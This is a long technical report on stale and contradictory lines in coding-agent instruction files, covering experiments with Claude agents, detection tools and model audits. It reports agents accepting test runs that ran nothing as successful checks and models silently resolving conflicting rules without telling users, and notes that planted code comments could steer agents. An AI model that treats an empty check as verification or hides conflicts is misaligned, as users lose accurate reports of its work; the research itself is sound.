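Mehtiyev and colleagues took three stale instruction lines from active open-source projects instead of constructing their own. Each line had been correct until a later commit moved the code or tests it named. They then put small bugs into the projects and had agents fix the bugs with the line left stale, corrected or removed. They used 22 tasks and two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code. They repeated each combination of task, model and line version five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs.

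| Project | What the stale line contains | Runs with the stale line that used the old path |
|---|---|---|
| pyflow, which analyses Python code | A command that runs one group of tests | 78 of 80 |
| aghub, a Rust project | Steps for adding an agent, with the folder for its code | 55 of 80 |
| cog, which packages machine-learning models | The file that holds an interface | 0 of 84 |

Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever of the three versions of the line they had. A benchmark that counts only successful fixes would have shown no difference between the versions.

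#### How a test run with no tests passes

The pyflow case shows how an agent can mistake a failed check for a successful one. In one typical run, it happened as follows:

1. In July 2026 the developers moved a group of tests from `tests/ifds` to `tests/analysis/ifds`. They edited AGENTS.md twice afterwards but left the command `pytest tests/ifds` in it.
2. The researchers created a bug by negating a condition, which made one test fail, and gave Sonnet a bug report.
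3. Sonnet found and fixed the bug in three tool calls: a search, a read and an edit.
4. To check the fix, it ran the documented command and piped the output through `tail`, a program that prints only the last lines of a text.
5. pytest could not find the folder, ran no tests and exited with an error code. By default, however, a shell reports the exit code of the last command in a pipe. Since `tail` had worked, the shell reported success and Claude Code did not mark the call as an error.
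6. The printed text still included a message that no tests had run. Sonnet made two more attempts before it managed to test the fix.

With the corrected line, Sonnet checked the fix in one call. With the line removed, it needed two.

A shell option called `pipefail` changes the behaviour in step 5:

```
pytest tests/ifds | tail -20   # reports success
set -o pipefail
pytest tests/ifds | tail -20   # reports an error
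```

Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest this option, and also that agents should treat "no tests ran" as a failure, but they tested neither.

In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of those calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix tested nothing. Sonnet always ran real tests later, but two of the 38 Haiku runs that used the old path never went on to run tests anywhere else. In harder tasks, where the first fix is more often wrong, a check that runs no tests could let a bug through.

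#### Why agents used one line and ignored another

All three lines were in the agent's context in every session, but agents acted on a line only when the task involved what it described. Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, and Sonnet copied the documented test command in full in 35 of its 40 runs.

In cog, no task needed the file that the stale line named. The bugs were in the same package, but the agent found the right file within two calls by using the bug report or looking quickly at the package. The result does not show that agents ignore outdated locations in general, because an agent asked to change the interface itself might well have used the line.

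In the aghub runs, a precise bug report reduced the effect of a stale line but did not always remove it. When the report mentioned only the general area of the bug, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function, Haiku usually searched for the name and used the old folder in 4 of 20 runs. Sonnet still used the old folder in 12 of 20, even though the report gave the function's current module.

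Even with the stale line deleted, agents still tried the old aghub folder in 20 of 80 runs, because the structure of the code made it a natural guess. In pyflow, Sonnet used as many tool calls with no test command as with the stale one, since it had to work out how to run the tests. Correcting the line worked best, as it did with conventions.

#### Why no agent repaired the file

In 130 of the 133 runs where an agent used an old path, it found the current location, usually after a search and typically within two calls. It could then finish its task without relying on the stale line. No agent edited an instruction file or suggested correcting the line in its final reply, so the next session would start with the same outdated instruction.

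The prompt contained only a bug report, with no request to maintain documentation. In 22 of its 120 aghub runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of CLAUDE.md in its final reply, often adding that it had left the file alone because the file was not part of the bug. This restraint is sensible, and many teams ask for it. For example, the warehouse service's rule "Change only the files that the task names" would forbid repairing CLAUDE.md.

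Agents also rarely told the user about the stale line. Only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned it, and 17 of those came from Sonnet's 20 pyflow runs in which the bug report named the faulty function. In those runs, Sonnet usually came across the stale command while checking its fix. In the 20 runs where it came across the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, it never mentioned it.

Session logs are not much help either, because agents cited the instruction file before using the old path in only 2 of the 133 runs.

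### Why the two kinds of line have different costs

A wrong path in an instruction file produces an error or an empty result, and the correct path can usually be found in the repository, but code that follows a wrong convention still works and stays in the project after the session ends.

The division is not absolute. The aghub line explains where to put the code for a new agent, but all eight aghub tasks were bug fixes. A coding agent that followed this line when adding a component might recreate the old folder for the new file, which would damage the project's structure. The warehouse service's line about API handlers carries the same risk when somebody asks for a new handler.

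A missing fact can also lead to wrong code if the agent cannot find it elsewhere. Mohammadi and colleagues deleted files containing values that the agents needed. In all eight trials, Claude Opus reported that it could not proceed. GPT-5 in Codex never reported this and produced wrong code instead. Haiku created the missing file in three of eight trials.

### Which stale lines to fix first

A stale path or command adds roughly N × r × c tool calls a week, where N is the number of sessions per week, r is the share of sessions that reach the line, and c is the number of extra calls each time. On the pyflow command, Sonnet used 7.8 calls per run with the stale line and 5.8 with the corrected one, so c is about 2.

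Suppose a team runs 100 sessions a week and 90 of them run the tests. A stale test command then adds about 180 calls a week, as many as it takes to complete 31 bug fixes of the kind in the study. A stale procedure that only five sessions need adds at most about ten calls, and a stale location that no task needs adds none. If correcting the line takes an agent six calls, the next three sessions that need it save that many.

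The estimate of two calls is uncertain. Mehtiyev and colleagues label it exploratory, and it does not hold up after correction for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference. They also did not measure r, which a team has to estimate for itself. For a directory, the Git history gives a rough idea:

```
# recent commits that touched the API handlers
git rev-list --count --since="3 months ago" HEAD -- src/routes/ src/api/handlers/

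# all recent commits
git rev-list --count --since="3 months ago" HEAD
```

The harm from a stale convention should be measured by how much code has to be converted, not by tool calls. If ten sessions a week each add two print calls to a project that has moved to logging, the team has 160 calls to convert after eight weeks. This work keeps growing, whereas a stale path still takes only a one-line edit to fix. The new print calls also become examples for later agents to copy.

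A reasonable order of work, though nobody has tested it, is:

1. Conventions that affect correctness or security, such as how the code stores money or handles input.
2. Commands that most sessions run, especially the one that checks every change.
3. Other conventions that apply to most new code.
4. Procedures and locations, starting with the parts of the project that change most often.

Most repositories with instruction files have the kinds of rules that cause more trouble when out of date. Zarzycki found rules on code conventions in 74.4% of these repositories and rules on building, environment and delivery in 72.6%.

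### Giving existing code precedence

The extra sentence in Xu and Wu's experiment instructs the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when a repository's documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. A developer adds the sentence once to the user-level file, and it applies to every project.

Adding the sentence raised the share of choices that matched the existing code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs, and Codex stopped rewriting old modules. The tests passed in every run, compared with 89.4% of runs without the sentence. Adding it takes little work, and nobody has to find the stale line first.

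But the file was outdated in every project, so the experiment could not show what happens when the code is outdated and the file is right.

#### During a migration

Suppose the warehouse team decides to move from print to logging and updates AGENTS.md before converting the old modules. An agent told to follow the code when it disagrees with the documentation should then write print, and each new feature would give the team more code to convert.

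A written rule normally prevents this. Zhu and colleagues tested such a rule in four open-source projects where all the related code returned data in one format and the rule required another. Without the rule, agents used the new format in none of 120 runs. With it in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, they used the new format and passed the tests in 117 of 120. The sentence would probably cancel much of that benefit, although nobody has tested it together with such a rule.

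A project rule can state that it takes precedence over existing code, but the agent then has two contradictory instructions, and Anthropic warns that Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Since the sentence is in one developer's personal file, colleagues working on the same migration could also get different code from the same request.

#### After a new security rule

A team that finds a security flaw may add a rule such as "Use parameterized queries" before it has fixed every old query. The sentence would then direct the agent towards the unsafe pattern.

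The closest evidence comes from Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They removed security-critical code from real C and C++ projects and asked five agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When the similar code was insecure, the agents wrote secure code less often, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell from 91% to 42%.

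Without further instructions, the gap was between 25 and 49 points, depending on the agent. It widened to between 39 and 55 points when the prompt included an instruction to follow the repository's structure and style. That instruction is broader than Xu and Wu's sentence, and the researchers did not test a specific security rule in an instruction file. The result still suggests that a general preference for existing code is risky in a project with known flaws.

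General reminders to follow good security practice or avoid copying bugs only reduced the gap to between 11 and 32 points. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so a separate review may catch some flaws that a warning doesn't prevent.

#### A narrower version

The sentence also works only if the agent reads the relevant code. Xu and Wu's projects had three to eight modules and one request each. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) studied longer tasks and found that agents read 83.6% of the relevant code on the first turn but only 35.4% on the fifth.

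A team could keep most of the benefit by limiting the sentence to descriptions and marking the rules that are meant to change the code. This version is untested:

```
# In the user-level file
If an instruction file describes existing code incorrectly,
follow the code. Always follow security rules and rules
marked "New code". List every mismatch in your final reply.
```

# In the project's AGENTS.md
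- New code: use the logging library, even where existing
  modules use print().
```

Asking the agent to list mismatches is useful on its own. The list would have exposed the conflicting instructions that Codex followed without comment, and a maintainer can use it to correct the file.

### What system prompts and training could change

Xu and Wu propose that the makers of coding agents put the precedence rule in the system prompt. Developers would benefit without doing anything, but the rule would also apply to projects in the middle of a migration, whose developers might not know why agents kept writing the old form. Requiring agents to report mismatches by default is less risky because it does not decide which side is right.

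They also suggest training models to check descriptions against the code. Here too, the file may be right and the code wrong. If the file were wrong in every training example, a model could learn to prefer the code. Guo and colleagues similarly warn that models trained on conflicting instructions can learn shortcuts, such as refusing too many requests.

Training would therefore need pairs of projects with the same file and the same code but different histories. In one, the commits would show that the team changed the code after writing the line, and in the other, that the team added the line to replace an existing convention. A model could do well on both only by checking the history, or by asking the user when the history was unclear. A script could score the result, as Xu and Wu's did when it classified each choice.

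Sun and colleagues recommend that training include many tasks where the existing code is vulnerable, so that models learn when to depart from a project's habits. This training should not teach models to let code override instructions in general, because an attacker could then steer an agent through a comment or a planted example. The model needs to treat code as evidence of how the project works but ignore commands hidden in it.

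## Finding statements that no longer match the code

Xu and Wu report that for 24 days, an AGENTS.md in OpenAI's Codex repository contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. A short script could have found that line, because Git shows whether a path exists. Checking a sentence about what a module does takes more work, since a person or a language model has to read the code. Agents seldom report the stale lines they come across in ordinary tasks, so a maintainer has to search for them separately, and it makes sense to start with the easiest checks.

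### Comparing two versions of the project

The simplest check is whether everything the file names exists. On its own, this raises many false alarms, because instruction files also contain example paths, files that the build creates and ordinary words in code formatting. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, reduced the false alarms by adding a second test. Their program, DOCER, flags a name only if the project used to contain it:

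1. Regular expressions, which are patterns for text of a certain shape, extract anything in the document that looks like a name from the code, such as text between backticks.
2. The program counts the exact matches for each name in an older version of the source code and drops names that have none.
3. It counts again in the current version and flags the names whose count has fallen to zero.

The choice of older version affects what the check can find. Tan and colleagues used the version from the document's last edit, whereas Treude and Baltes, who ran DOCER on instruction files, used the one from the file's first commit. Suppose the warehouse team moves its API handlers in March and somebody corrects a typo in AGENTS.md in April. A comparison with April's version finds no change, because the old folder had already gone. A comparison with the first commit finds the stale path, but it misses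 any name that entered the file later and has since gone stale. The best starting point is the commit that added the path, which is easy to find for a single line:

```
# the commit that first added this path to the file
added=$(git log -S'src/api/handlers' --format=%H -- AGENTS.md | tail -1)

# did the folder exist then, and does it exist now?
git ls-tree --name-only $added src/api/handlers
git ls-tree --name-only HEAD src/api/handlers

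# the last commit that touched the folder, with renames
git show -M --stat --oneline $(git log -1 --format=%H -- src/api/handlers)
```

In the warehouse service, the first `ls-tree` command prints the path and the second prints nothing, so the line is stale. The last command lists renames such as `src/{api/handlers => routes}/stock.py`, which shows the file's new location. If neither `ls-tree` command prints anything, the path was wrong from the start or is only an example.

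#### How many files the check flags

Treude and Baltes applied the check to 612 instruction files in 356 randomly chosen repositories. DOCER's patterns extracted 29,454 candidate references, of which 18,048 appeared in the source code at the file's first commit. Of these verified references, 230 (1.27%) had since disappeared from the code. The missing references came from 82 repositories (23.0% of the sample), and the median affected repository had one. In Microsoft's pr-metrics, for example, the Copilot instructions still named tsyringe, a library the project no longer used.

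False alarms inflate the 23.0%. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flags and judged 32 (64%) to be genuine, 12 false and six unclear. The false ones were mostly common words that had once appeared in the source and that DOCER mistook for code. If 64% of all 230 flags are genuine, that makes about 147. At least half of the affected repositories had only one flag, so one false alarm is often enough to count a repository by mistake. By a rough calculation, between 15% and 19% of the repositories have a genuine stale reference.

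Other errors make the figure too low. The check never tested names that developers added after the first commit. It also dropped the 11,406 candidates that were missing from the source at that point, including any that were wrong when they were written. It cannot flag a name that still appears anywhere in the code. If two old handlers are still in `src/api/handlers/` while every new one goes into `src/routes/`, the line passes because the old path exists.

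A name can also disappear from the code without making the document wrong. Tan and colleagues notified 15 Google projects of outdated references. Four responded positively, four called the reports false alarms and seven did not reply. In one false alarm, the source code no longer used a build option, but people with several versions of Python still needed it. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023) describes a later version of the tool, which therefore reads a list of names to ignore.

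#### Paths that were never right

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) looked for missing paths in far more projects. They extracted 41,090 paths from instruction files in early 2026 and could not find 2,182 of them (5.3%). After reviewing a sample of 180 missing paths, they estimated that 42% of all the missing paths were real errors, which is 2.2% of all paths extracted. The rest were mainly placeholders, files that the build generates, or text that was not a repository path.

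A missing path was much more likely to be a real error if it had existed when somebody wrote the line. In the sample, 30 of the 32 such paths (94%) were real errors, compared with 31% of those that had never existed. This is why DOCER's second test is useful. The 94% is also much better than the 64% Treude and Baltes found, probably because a path is harder to confuse with an ordinary word.

But among missing paths, those that never existed are four times as common as those that once did, so they still account for about 56% of the real errors. Some named `skill.md` when the file was `SKILL.md`, some described a planned layout that nobody built, and others seem to be invented. They can mislead an agent in the same way as stale paths, although they were never correct. A check that flags only paths that once existed misses all of them.

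Someone scanning hundreds of repositories needs the second test to limit false alarms. The maintainer of one file can skip it and review every missing path by hand, because the median project has only nine paths in its instruction files. Searching for the file name often finds the right path. In 27 of the 76 real errors in the sample, a file with the same name existed elsewhere in the repository.

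### Commands, versions and counts

A command can name a script that exists and still fail, so the surest check is to run it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this in a clean environment, since a developer's own machine may have a tool installed that the project no longer declares. A quicker check for test commands is `uv run pytest --collect-only -q`, which lists the tests that pytest would run without running them and returns an error if there are none. The `--collect-only` option would also have exposed the outdated pyflow command, which pointed to a folder that had moved.

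Comparing a version number or count with the file that holds the true value is enough to check it. The Supabase skill file that still named React 18 contradicted the project's list of dependencies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a file with 35 rules whose header still listed 29. A script can recount the rules, but deleting a number that no agent needs is simpler.

Several open-source tools automate such checks, and two have almost the same name. agentslint looks for missing paths, broken links, commands whose target does not exist and development tools that the project does not declare. It never runs the commands, so it is safe to use on an unfamiliar repository. *Your AGENTS.md is probably lying* describes a separate tool, agents-lint, which also looks for outdated framework patterns and scores each file out of 100. A missing testing section counts as an issue, so the score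 does not measure accuracy alone. A third tool, agents-doctor, which its developer introduced in the forum post *Built a small CLI to detect AGENTS.md drift*, checks paths and commands and shows which instruction files apply to a given folder.

RealityLint compares claims about language versions, network ports and environment variables with the project's configuration, and skips any claim it cannot check against local files. It was built for READMEs and other documentation but accepts custom file patterns, so a team can point it at AGENTS.md. prumo finds broken paths and can repair them, but it rewrites a moved path only if Git recorded the rename. agnix has 454 rules for many kinds of agent configuration. Most of these rules test whether a file has a valid format, so a file can pass them and still describe the project wrongly. Before relying on any of these tools, a team should try it on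 a few lines it knows are out of date.

Mechanical checks find only the patterns someone has encoded. Over the six weeks he recorded, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check each time a new kind of stale statement appeared, and a different kind appeared within one to nine days. He found outdated counts of skills and scripts after adding a check for files that must change together, then found references to retired scripts after adding a check for those counts.

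### Techniques from other kinds of documentation

Researchers have built checkers for many kinds of documentation, and Treude and Baltes propose adapting four more of them to instruction files. One of the four has since been tested on a large scale.

| Developed for | What it would check in an instruction file | Status |
|---|---|---|
| READMEs and wikis | Names of functions, files and constants | Tried in 356 repositories |
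| Architecture descriptions | Which parts of the project may use which | Tried on 184 rules |
| Code comments | Instructions that mention renamed or deleted code | Proposed |
| API documentation | Descriptions of an agent's tools that no longer match the tools | Proposed |
| Installation guides | Versions of languages and libraries | Proposed by researchers, available in some tools |

Comment checkers may be the hardest to adapt because they compare a comment with the code next to it, while a line in AGENTS.md can refer to code anywhere in the repository. A checker would first have to find the code it refers to. API documentation is easier to check because each description belongs to a particular function or tool, and a program can compare the documented parameter names and types with those in the code.

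Ghimire and Damian tested the architecture technique on rules about imports, such as "never import tokio directly outside of runtime/". Claude Opus 5.5 converted each rule into a form that a program could test, and a researcher reviewed the conversion. The program flagged 51 of the 184 rules as already broken on the day they were written, and human review confirmed 33. Most false alarms came from converted rules that did not match the original sentence or left out an exception.

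A rule that the code breaks may still be current. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. When one project's developers wrote a rule against importing MUI, a library of interface components, their code had 132 imports of it. It had 74 when the researchers checked again. The team was moving away from MUI, so changing the rule to match the code would have worked against that plan.

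### Audits by a language model

An audit by an agent can check statements that no script has a pattern for. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's personal repository of Markdown documents and scripts, a read-only agent compares the documentation with the repository and its Git history once a month. To measure how many stale statements this audit finds, he ran it on a copy of the repository from just before three commits that had corrected many such statements, which gave him 47 real faults with known answers. He also planted 20 errors and hid them from `git status` and `git diff` so that the agent could not find them by listing recent changes. He ran the audit three times with each of three models.

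| Model | Real faults found per run | Planted faults found per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.2% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.1% | 83.3% |

Opus may have done worse than Sonnet on the real faults because it had Haiku read the files. All three models raised few false alarms, with eight across the nine runs, and at least 93% of the findings in each run were correct. The runs also found nine stale statements missing from the answer key.

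The recall figures are probably too high. An earlier model audit had found 22 of the 47 real faults, so the answer key is weighted towards faults that models can detect. The test also covers only one repository, and most of its documents are not instruction files.

#### Why repeating the audit helps only a little

The three Sonnet runs together found 30 of the 47 real faults, or 63.8%. If every fault had the same 49.6% chance of discovery in each run, independently of the other runs, three runs would have found far more:

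1 − (1 − 0.496)³ ≈ 0.87

That is about 41 faults instead of 30. The runs therefore tended to miss the same faults. The results fit a simple model in which Sonnet has a 78% chance of finding each of 30 faults and no chance of finding the other 17. One run would then find about 23 faults, two runs 28 or 29, and three runs nearly all 30. Under this model, a second run is worthwhile, but a third would find only about one more fault.

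Changing the model may help more. Haiku and Opus found five of the 17 faults that Sonnet missed in all three of its runs, although they had six runs between them. None of the nine runs found the other 12.

The nine runs together found 30 of the 37 faults that contradicted another current file, but only 2 of the 5 that could be recognised only from the Git history. An agent that compares current documents with each other can miss an error that they all repeat.

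#### Why planted faults flatter a detector

Every model found far more of the planted faults than of the real ones. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi made each planted fault contradict another document, the list of files or the Git history. He created the faults by changing true statements, so the correct version remained elsewhere. Real changes often leave less evidence. If a team changes how it releases software without writing down the new procedure, the old description may contradict nothing in the repository.

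The type of planted fault mattered as well. These are the results for all nine runs combined:

| Planted fault | Found |
|---|---|
| Wrong time for a scheduled job | 27 of 27 |
| Renamed identifier | 25 of 27 |
| Path that does not exist | 43 of 54 |
| Altered rule | 7 of 9 |
| Wrong count | 26 of 36 |
| Wrong description of what a script does | 6 of 18 |
| Outdated deadline | 3 of 9 |

The models did best on faults that ordinary code can often check. They still missed a fifth of the dead paths, whereas a script that tests whether each path exists would miss very few. They found only a third of the wrong descriptions of scripts, the kind of fault a team most needs a model to find. A maintainer should therefore fix the paths, commands and counts with a script first, then ask the model to concentrate on descriptions of how things work.

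#### Audits that start from a change

Another approach is to give the model a single commit and ask which statements that commit made wrong. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that does this for READMEs and other documentation, but does not test it on instruction files. An inexpensive model call first discards commits unlikely to affect the documentation. One agent then compares the documentation with the repository, and another with outside sources such as web addresses and package registries. A final model call removes duplicates and doubtful findings.

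On 6,000 recent commits from six popular projects, READU found 244 new errors with a precision of 75%, at an average cost of less than one cent per commit. DOCER found none; it detects only names that no longer exist in the code, while many of the errors concerned values or behaviour. For example, one README still gave a fixed setting of 30 steps for generating an image, although the program's default was nine.

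Of READU's 81 false alarms, 32 were apparent errors that an earlier commit had introduced. They count as false alarms because READU's task is to find new errors, but a maintainer auditing a whole file would want to see them. If all 32 are genuine, READU's precision for such an audit is about 85%. Another 14 false alarms concerned lists that were deliberately incomplete. The same false alarm is likely in instruction files, because a layout section often names only the main folders.

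Maintainers of Linux, Spring Boot and TensorFlow confirmed all 44 errors that Baek and colleagues reported to them. The other three projects, which account for about four-fifths of the 244 findings, had not replied. The researchers did not measure recall, because nobody knows how many errors the 6,000 commits caused.

#### Whether models notice that information is out of date

Part of the difficulty may be that models do not readily work out what a change implies. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tests this on an assistant's memory of conversations with a user. In one example, the user mentions cycling to work every day and months later reports a broken leg. The second message does not mention cycling, but the assistant should stop suggesting it for the commute. The benchmark has 400 such cases, each with three questions, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

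The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 managed 15.7%. These models date from February and March 2026, so newer ones may do much better, but the differences between the types of question are informative. For Gemini 3.1 Pro they were:

| Type of question | The same fact changed | Another fact changed and made it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, such as "Does the user still cycle to work?" | 92% | 69% |
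| A request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| A request that mentions neither fact | 71% | 55% |

Gemini usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but often accepted it when a request assumed it was true. A stale line in an instruction file resembles such a request because the agent receives it as part of what the user wants, while an audit is closer to a direct question. This may be one reason why agents seldom mention a stale path when they use it, even though an audit with the same model can find many.

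The comparison is limited because STALE puts both the old and the new information in the model's input, while an auditing agent has to find the relevant code itself. The benchmark also covers everyday life rather than software.

Chao and colleagues got better results by checking old memories when new information arrived. Their prototype, CUPMem, marks each affected memory as current, outdated or uncertain before anyone asks about it. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall benchmark score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although the same researchers also designed the benchmark. The system in a follow-up paper, *PACMI* (2026), records where each memory came from, so it can also re-evaluate memories that depend on one that has changed.

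A maintainer can apply the same idea by checking first the lines whose subject has changed most since somebody last edited them. prumo ranks the sections of a file in this way, and Git can do it for a single line:

```
# the commit that last changed the line about API handlers
edited=$(git blame --porcelain -L '/API handlers/,+1' AGENTS.md | head -1 | cut -d' ' -f1)

# commits to the handlers since then
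git rev-list --count $edited..HEAD -- src/api/handlers src/routes
```

An audit is more likely to find a problem in a line with a high count, but the line may still be correct, since most changes to a handler do not affect where handlers are located.

These results also suggest how to word the request. The following prompt, which nobody has tested, turns every statement into a direct question and sends the agent to the Git history:

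```
Check each statement that AGENTS.md makes about this project.
For each one, find the code, configuration or commit that
would show whether it is still true. Read the Git history
of the files involved, not only their current contents.
Answer "true", "false" or "cannot tell", and give evidence.
Include the statements that you find to be true.
Do not change any files.
```

With the full list, a maintainer can see which statements the agent skipped. The maintainer can also ask a colleague about the statements the agent marked "cannot tell".

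### In what order to use the methods

1. **Test every path and name.** This takes minutes and costs nothing, so it is worth repeating after every large reorganisation of the code. It cannot detect a wrong statement about something that still exists.
2. **Run the commands and compare versions and counts with their sources.** A command that succeeds may still be the wrong one, for instance if it runs only half of the tests.
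3. **Audit what is left with a model, then repeat the audit with a different one.** Start with the lines whose subject has changed most. The audit is likely to miss changes that left no trace in a current file, so a clean report does not mean that the file is correct.
4. **Ask the team about conventions.** The other methods can show that the code does not follow a convention, but often not whether the team still wants it.

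## Finding rules that contradict each other

An instruction file can match the code exactly and still contain rules that an agent cannot follow together. Checks for stale statements often miss these conflicts because each rule may be reasonable by itself. To find them, a maintainer has to compare the rules with each other and consider the tasks that agents do.

### Kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict is between two rules in the same file. Dos Santos and colleagues found a rule in the instruction file of inkline, a library of interface components, to put components in `packages/ui/components`. A later section on creating a component requires a new folder in `packages/components`, so an agent that adds a component has to break one of the rules. One of the paths may be left over from an earlier layout, in which case a check for missing paths might also find it.

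Rules in different files can also conflict, and someone who reads only AGENTS.md won't notice. A developer's user-level file is not in the repository, so colleagues never review it. Skills often overlap because teams copy them from several sources. *One Skill Too Many* (2026), a study of 20,947 repositories, reports that nearly one in four skills is installed alongside another that does the same job. The model chooses between them by name and description alone. In tests with three models, the agent used the skill it read first, and it almost always read that skill before changing any file.

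A rule may also contradict an enforced check. If the instruction file limits lines to 80 characters, as adk-python's did, but the formatter allows 100, the agent breaks lines at 80 and the formatter joins some of them again, so the rule only creates extra work. Conflicts like this can arise whenever a rule is stated in more than one place. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) found 13 cases in which the system prompt of a February 2026 version of Claude Code repeated a constraint in two or three places with slightly different wording. The copies agreed at the time, but a later edit to one of them could make them conflict.

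Other rules conflict only in certain tasks. The same prompt required the model to "ALWAYS use" TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a task list, but its instructions for commits and pull requests prohibited the tool. The prompt of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, required a sentence of explanation before every tool call and fewer than three lines of output. An agent might follow both rules in a task with one tool call, but not in one with ten. Mason read the prompts but did not run the agents, so it is unclear how often these conflicts caused mistakes.

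### Divergence

Requirements engineers call this last kind of conflict "divergence". The idea goes back to *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998). Goals diverge if a system can meet all of them in general but not when a particular boundary condition holds. *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a mine pump that must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane. These goals conflict only when the mine has high water and methane at the same time.

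The formal definition uses the goals G1 to Gn, a set of facts about the surroundings called Dom, and the boundary condition BC. The goals diverge if three things are true:

1. Dom, BC and all the goals together are contradictory.
2. Leaving out any one of the goals removes the contradiction.
3. BC is not simply ¬(G1 ∧ … ∧ Gn), the statement that at least one goal fails.

Without the third condition, "somebody broke a rule" would count as an explanation of every conflict. Two rules from the warehouse service fit the definition:

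```
G1   Change only the files that the task names.
G2   Add a test for every new function.
Dom  Tests are in tests/, separate from the code.
BC   The task asks for a new function and names
     only the file that the function belongs in.
```

Suppose the task is to add the function `reserve()` to `src/stock.py`. The first condition holds because G2 requires a test, under Dom the test belongs in `tests/`, and G1 forbids any change there. The second holds because the agent could write the test if G1 were removed, and would not have to if G2 were removed. The third holds because BC describes the task and does not mention a broken rule.

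Whether G1 and G2 conflict depends on Dom as much as on the rules. Rust projects commonly keep unit tests in the same file as the code, and an agent in such a project could follow both rules. A reviewer who sees only the two rules therefore cannot tell whether they conflict.

Degiovanni and colleagues wrote a program that searches for boundary conditions. It builds a graph of all the ways to satisfy the goals, treats whatever the graph excludes as a candidate, and then tests the candidate against the second condition. Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) replaced the graph with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate formulas and keeps the best. This version could handle larger specifications. Both programs need goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Few lines in an instruction file could be written that way, since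 a rule like "Give variables clear names" has no obvious formula.

Divergence is part of the wider study of how requirements affect each other. The survey *Requirements Interaction Management* (2003) covers cases where meeting one requirement makes another easier or harder to meet. Work on inconsistency management covers finding and resolving contradictions. Van Lamsweerde and colleagues note that inconsistencies arise as requirements come in from several stakeholders. Instruction files similarly collect rules from several developers and agents.

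### How models respond to contradictory rules

In experiments, the order of two contradictory rules affects which one a model follows, but the studies disagree on which position is better.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on short tasks with incompatible instructions, such as different ways of capitalising the same field name. A program determined which instruction each reply followed. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time.

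*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in writing tasks, where models were more likely to satisfy constraints that came later in the prompt. The study tested different, mostly older models and used GPT-4o to judge the replies, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

OpenAI relies on later text overriding earlier text, but Laddha and colleagues found that gpt-oss, the company's family of open-weight models, followed the first of two conflicting lines in a message about three times in four. They did not test OpenAI's commercial models, which may behave differently. Until someone tests those models, a team should not count on a later rule overriding an earlier one.

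Where a rule is stored also affects which of two contradictory rules a model follows. *Harness-IF* reports a pilot experiment with 916 runs, in which nine older models received contradictory rules at different levels of a coding agent's instructions. The models favoured project files over tool and skill descriptions, while system prompts and user requests tied with project files for first place. The tie suggests that a typed request may not reliably override the project file, although the *AGENTS.md* site gives the request precedence. The pilot used only four pairs of rules, and three of the nine models did not show exactly this order.

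Models often don't mention conflicting instructions in their replies. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that would signal a conflict and found them in at most 2.9% of any model's replies. In *ConInstruct*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alerted the user most often, in 45% of cases, compared with about 2.5% for GPT-4o. Xu and Wu found that when an instruction file contradicted the code, Claude Code was much better at reporting the conflict, but Codex was not.

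Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, show that models can identify a conflict when asked about it but leave it out of their answers to ordinary tasks. They gave five small and medium-sized models two opposing roles, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser. When they asked whether the roles were compatible, 96% of the replies mentioned a conflict or at least a tension. When they set an ordinary task under the same instructions, such as deciding whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, half of the replies mentioned neither a conflict nor a tension. Reading the answers more closely would not always reveal the problem, because 35% of those that looked like compromises still favoured one role.

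Mason argues that an agent cannot detect a conflict while resolving it, because the judgement that lets it carry on hides the contradiction. Lee and colleagues' results support a weaker version of this claim. The same model can often find the conflict when asked about it directly, which is how a detector based on a language model works.

### How well detectors work

Dos Santos and colleagues used a model to detect four kinds of fault in 100 files, and it was least precise at detecting conflicts. Of the 28 conflicts it reported, 16 were confirmed, a precision of 57%, compared with more than 80% for each of the other three faults. Checking 12 false alarms in 100 files is not much extra work, but it is unknown how many conflicts the model missed.

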